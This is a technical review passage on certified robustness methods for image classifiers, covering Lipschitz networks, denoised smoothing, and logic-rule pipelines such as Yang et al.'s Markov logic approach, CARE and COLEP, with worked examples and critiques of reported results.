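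In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best scores among the Lipschitz networks they compare. On CIFAR-10, their largest model classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 81.7% at radius 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% at radius 0.14, and another trained for larger alterations certifies 22.4% at radius 1.0.

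The DRT ensembles of 2022 still score higher at larger radii, with 60.2% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 44.4% at radius 1.0 on ImageNet. But they need 300,000 network runs per image to reach these scores, and they are much less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and colleagues introduced a newer form of smoothing, diffusion-denoised smoothing, in 2022. It uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classification. The denoiser introduces errors of its own, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better certificates after training the classifier to handle them. On ImageNet, this method uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters and one classifier with 87 million.

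Neither line of work relies on ensembles or gradient diversity. Hu and colleagues gained from larger networks and from extra training images generated by a diffusion model. The extra images raised one CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%, a bigger improvement than DRT made to a plain ensemble at any radius on that dataset. Ensembles could still be useful alongside denoisers. Horváth and colleagues combined four older denoisers with a single classifier and raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.378 to 0.445.

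## Adding logical rules to neural networks

The base models in a DRT ensemble all perform the same task, so an alteration that fools one may well fool the others. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines networks that perform different tasks on the same input. One network might estimate whether a photograph shows a stop sign, while others detect an octagon or the word "STOP". Logical rules link these predictions, so if an attacker fools only the first network, its prediction will conflict with the others.

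### From sensors to a final answer

Each neural network is a sensor that outputs the probability p of one fact about the input. A Markov logic network combines these probabilities with a set of rules, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. It scores every possible world, meaning every way of marking the facts true or false.

The score of a world is e raised to the sum of the log odds, log[p/(1−p)], of every fact that is true in it and the weight of every rule that holds in it. The final probability of a fact is Z₁/Z₂, where Z₁ is the total score of the worlds in which the fact is true and Z₂ is the total score of all worlds. Using log odds ensures that a pipeline without rules returns each sensor's own p.

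Suppose an attacker has lowered a stop-sign sensor's output to 0.3 on a photograph of a real stop sign, while a sensor for the word "STOP" still outputs 0.9. The word and the sign can each be present or absent, which gives four possible worlds. The rule "STOP implies stop sign" has weight 3 and is false only in the world where the word is present and the sign is absent. It multiplies the scores of the other three worlds by e³, or about 20.

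| Stop sign | Word "STOP" | Score, word sensor at 0.9 | Score, word sensor at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 77.5 | 3.7 |
| True | False | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| False | True | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| False | False | 20.1 | 20.1 |

With the word sensor at 0.9, the final probability of a stop sign is 86.1/115.2, or about 0.75, so the pipeline still gives the right answer. If the attacker also pushes the word sensor down to 0.3, the probability falls to about 0.37.

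The rule also gives the attacker a new target. If the stop-sign sensor outputs 0.3 and the word sensor 0.1 for a different sign, the final probability of a stop sign is 0.32, but raising the word sensor alone to 0.9 lifts it to 0.75. The rule "stop sign implies octagon" instead lowers the probability of a stop sign when the octagon sensor's output is low, which helps if an attacker has made another sign look like a stop sign.

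### Why exact certification is hard

#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, such as how many settings of a circuit's switches turn on a lamp. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody knows such a method, and finding one would also prove that P = NP.

Computing Z₁ and Z₂ is #P-hard for rules in general. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is no easier, even though it only requires deciding whether small changes in the sensors' outputs can move the final probability by δ or more. Their proof shows how to count with a robustness checker.

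Let Z₀ be the total score of the worlds in which the fact is false. Now add an artificial weight β to every world in which the fact is true, so that the final probability becomes

e^β Z₁ / (Z₀ + e^β Z₁).

As β grows, this probability follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve is steepest where the probability is one half, which happens when e^β = Z₀/Z₁. The checker determines whether a small change in β moves the probability by less than δ, so running it with different values of δ until the result switches measures the steepness at that β. A second search, over β, finds the steepest point, which gives Z₀/Z₁ and therefore the original probability.

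The theorem concerns the worst case over all sets of rules, and small pipelines remain practical. A pipeline with 25 sensors has about 34 million worlds, and the reported time to certify one road sign is 5.39 seconds.

### A bound built from the sensors' certificates

The certificate has two stages. Randomized smoothing first limits how far each sensor's output can move. If a sensor's average output over noisy copies is g, then after any alteration of length up to r the average lies between

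Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + r/σ).

For example, if a sensor has g = 0.99 at σ = 0.5, alterations up to 0.5 cannot lower g below 0.91, and alterations up to 1.0 cannot lower it below 0.63. Yang and colleagues estimate g from samples and tighten the confidence level for each sensor so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

The next stage finds the lowest possible final probability while every sensor stays within its interval. It assumes an oracle, a procedure that computes Z₁ and Z₂ exactly. The search is difficult even with the oracle, because raising a sensor's output raises both sums and can raise or lower their ratio.

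They get around this with Lagrange multipliers. The method lets the sensor outputs used in Z₁ differ from those used in Z₂, and adds a term that charges λᵢ per unit of difference for sensor i. The charge is zero when the two sets of outputs agree, so the relaxed problem still includes every real case. Its minimum therefore cannot exceed the true one. Writing εᵢ for the shift in sensor i's log-odds, the logarithm of the final probability is at least

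min [ln Z₁ + Σ λᵢεᵢ] − max [ln Z₂ + Σ λᵢεᵢ].

Each part now has its own minimum or maximum, and any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. If λᵢ is at least 0, both bracketed expressions rise with εᵢ, and if λᵢ is at most −1, both fall. In either case, the extremes lie at the ends of the sensors' intervals, so the method doesn't need to search inside them. An upper bound follows in the same way.

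This monotonicity holds for shifts in log-odds, which the proof uses. The paper's main text instead states it for shifts in probability, where it is false for λᵢ = −1 even with one sensor and no rules.

Yang and colleagues look for good multipliers with a grid or random search, but within the two ranges they allow, the best value is always 0 or −1, because values further out only loosen the bound. In the stop-sign example, if the stop-sign sensor cannot fall below 0.3 and the word sensor stays between 0.9 and 0.99, the true minimum is 0.75. The method gives a lower bound of 0.68, which is still enough to certify the answer.

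### The road-sign test

The main experiment uses photographs of German road signs in 12 classes. Besides the classes, the pipeline has 13 attribute detectors for shapes, border colours, digits and other contents. Its rules state which attributes each sign has and which attributes exclude each other. The baseline is a single classifier with ordinary randomized smoothing. These are the best certified accuracies, in percent, over three noise levels:

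| Method | Radius 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 90.8 | 88.4 | 73.2 | 61.7 |
| Pipeline with rules | 96.0 | 91.0 | 75.5 | 62.5 |

The gain shrinks from 5.2 to 0.8 points as the radius grows. All the sensors receive the same altered image, and at large radii their intervals are too wide for the rules to help much.

The gap looks much larger at individual noise levels. With σ = 0.12, plain smoothing certifies nothing at radius 0.50 or 1.00, while the pipeline certifies 73.2% and 24.2%. Plain smoothing scores zero because sampling limits its certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.46 at this noise level. The authors cite the pipeline's scores as evidence that it still works when a developer has underestimated the attacker.

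The 24.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the method. At σ = 0.12 and radius 1.00, a sensor that outputs 1 on all 100,000 noisy copies has a guaranteed minimum of only about three in a million, and one that outputs 0 on every copy could rise almost to 1. The intervals for a stop sign and a yield sign therefore overlap almost completely. The pipeline can give only one answer for any set of sensor outputs that falls within both signs' intervals, so it could certify the images of at most one class.

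Yang and colleagues do not explain the figure in their discussion of the results or the appendix. An attack that reached only some of the sensors would explain it, but the appendix indicates that the road-sign attacker can reach them all. The 73.2% is hard to explain for the same reason, as is the 49.2% that the pipeline certifies at radius 1.00 with σ = 0.25. None of the best scores in the table depends on these results.

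### Words, primates and stock news

The rules helped much more with pictures of five-letter words. The task was to identify which of ten words a picture showed, and additional sensors identified the letter in each position. The best certified accuracy rose from 58.2% to 95.0% at radius 0.12 and from 25.3% to 69.3% at 0.50. A few letters are enough to identify one word out of ten, so the letter sensors can override a mistaken word sensor. At radius 1.00, the pipeline reached only 6.4%, compared with 2.6% without rules.

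In the test on 18 kinds of primate, the authors assumed that the attack reached only a fraction of the 25 sensors. This assumption is generous, since anyone who alters the photograph alters the input of every sensor. With σ and the radius both 0.50, the pipeline certified 82.9% when the attack reached a tenth of the sensors and 55.8% when it reached half. Without rules, the corresponding scores were 47.6% and 46.4%.

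This test also shows that incomplete rules can do harm. With half the sensors under attack, the pipeline scored 46.4% without any rules, 40.4% with only the rules about which species belong to which group, and 38.6% with only the rules about which categories exclude each other.

The stock-news test covers only the second stage of the certificate. Three language classifiers extract a share price, its percentage change and its direction from news articles, and the rules require the three values to be consistent. Because the authors had no good way to certify the classifiers against changes to the text, they assumed a drop in each classifier's confidence in its top answer. For a drop of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 94.7% to 100%, and for a drop of 0.9, it rose from 38.4% to 58.8%. The test does not show how many words would have to change to cause a drop of 0.5.

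### Objections to the pipeline

Plain smoothing is a weak baseline for judging a pipeline with 25 sensors. An appendix partly addresses this by using consistency training, a stronger method that trains a network to give similar outputs on different noisy copies of an input. On CIFAR-10, the pipeline raised certified accuracy from 36.2% to 37.4% at radius 1.0 and from 16.6% to 18.8% at 2.0, but lowered it from 57.4% to 56.2% at 0.5. The "attributes" in this test were random groupings of the ten classes, so the rules contained no knowledge about the images, and the small gains probably come from the extra networks.

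The method also needs attributes that people can label and rules they can write down. Yang and colleagues concede that their road-sign rules may not distinguish "yield" from "construction area" once an attacker has completely fooled the construction sensor. More rules would help, but each new fact doubles the number of worlds.

### CARE: smoothing the whole pipeline

*CARE* (Zhang, Linyi Li and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation by replacing exact inference with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that passes information along the edges of a graph. Each fact is a node, and an edge joins facts that appear in the same rule. Training alternates between adjusting the graph network to match the probabilities that the Markov logic network defines, with help from the correct labels, and adjusting the weights of the rules. The computation needed for an answer then grows in proportion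 to the number of rules instead of doubling with each fact.

The graph network only approximates the Markov logic network, so a certificate for the rules would no longer apply to it. CARE avoids this problem by smoothing the whole pipeline, just as a DRT ensemble is smoothed, so a poor approximation can lower accuracy but cannot make a certificate false. It also avoids the looseness of the earlier certificate, which considers each sensor's worst case separately even though a single change to the input would have to cause them all.

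Zhang and colleagues could therefore use far more rules. Their largest test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes such as "furry" and 28 broader groups, connected by 1,590 rules. At radius 2.0, CARE certified 61.8% of 500 photographs, while the best earlier method, consistency training, certified 36.0%. On road signs at radius 0.4, the scores were 84.4% and 83.3%, a difference of about five images out of 486.

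### Do the rules explain the gain?

CARE's experiments include ensembles without rules. One of them, SWEEN with six networks, certified 26.8% of the animals at radius 2.0 and 82.9% of the road signs at 0.4. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, going from 3 to 30 networks raised SWEEN's score on the animals only from 46.4% to 48.2%, while CARE reached 68.4%. Zhang and colleagues did not test DRT.

They also tested MultiTask, a single network that learns the attributes along with the classes but has no rules. On the animals, it certified 34.0% at radius 2.0, far below CARE. For malicious PDF files, the paper's introduction reports a rise from 22.6% to 54.5% when an attacker can change seven features of a file, but the 22.6% is SWEEN's result. MultiTask reached 53.8%, so nearly all of that gain is available without logical rules.

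Another comparison replaces the graph network with a linear classifier that receives the same sensor outputs. The linear classifier certified 34.0% to 36.4% of the animals at radius 2.0. The authors take this as proof that logical reasoning is necessary, but the evidence is weaker than that. The scores for one version of the linear classifier are identical to MultiTask's at every radius and noise level, which is probably a copying error. At σ = 1, the linear classifiers also did worse on unaltered photographs than the animal classifiers they were built on, with about 52% correct against 54% to 60%. A well-trained linear classifier could at least match the animal classifiers by ignoring the attributes. A stronger combining network without rules would be a better test.

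Adding attribute sensors raised the share of animals that CARE certified at radius 2.0, from 29.2% with 10 randomly chosen sensors to 49.0% with 50. Zhang and colleagues write that CARE beats the baselines with only 10 sensors, but at this radius both consistency training and SmoothAdv score higher.

CARE's road-sign results also cast doubt on the gain in the earlier paper, because a better-trained single network may do as well on road signs as 25 sensors with rules. Consistency training without rules reached a certified accuracy of 98.8% at radius 0.10 and 95.3% at 0.20, so its score at 0.12 must lie between those figures, as does the earlier pipeline's 96.0% at 0.12. The comparison is inexact because the two papers used different numbers of test images.

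Zhang and colleagues also attacked CARE directly. Most of these attacks targeted only the main classifier, which makes the other sensors look more reliable than they would be against an informed attacker. On five-letter words with σ = 0.25, CARE was 80.2% accurate against attacks of length 1.2 on the main classifier alone. When the attack also targeted the letter sensors, the best version of CARE was 58.6% accurate.

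### Later uses of the idea

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), which Linyi Li and Bo Li coauthored, criticises both earlier methods of inference because exact Markov logic takes exponential time and CARE's approximation introduces errors. It instead uses probabilistic circuits, which are graphs of sums and products that can compute the required probabilities exactly in a single pass. To keep the circuits manageable, it divides the rules among several of them, such as one for shapes and one for colours.

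COLEP instead returns a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%, and certifies a lower limit on that rate when an attacker alters the input. On road signs, animals and CIFAR-10, this limit was higher than that of an earlier smoothing method without rules. Kang and colleagues also prove that COLEP is likely to beat its main classifier used alone if the sensors and rules are informative enough.

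A correct rule may still be too weak to change an answer. In one of the paper's examples, an attacked speed-limit sign gets a stop-sign probability of 0.9, but the octagon sensor correctly outputs 0. With the experiments' rule weight of 1.5, the stop-sign probability falls only to 0.67. A weight of 3 would lower it to 0.31. Rules can also be wrong. The paper gives "speed limit signs are square" as an example for the road-sign data, but German speed-limit signs are round.

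*R²-Guard* (2024) applies logical rules to guardrails, which are filters that check language models for unsafe content. The rules describe how categories of unsafe content relate to one another. The paper argues that this explicit knowledge makes the filter more effective and more robust than one that learns only from data. It acknowledges that people have to define the detailed safety categories and how they connect.
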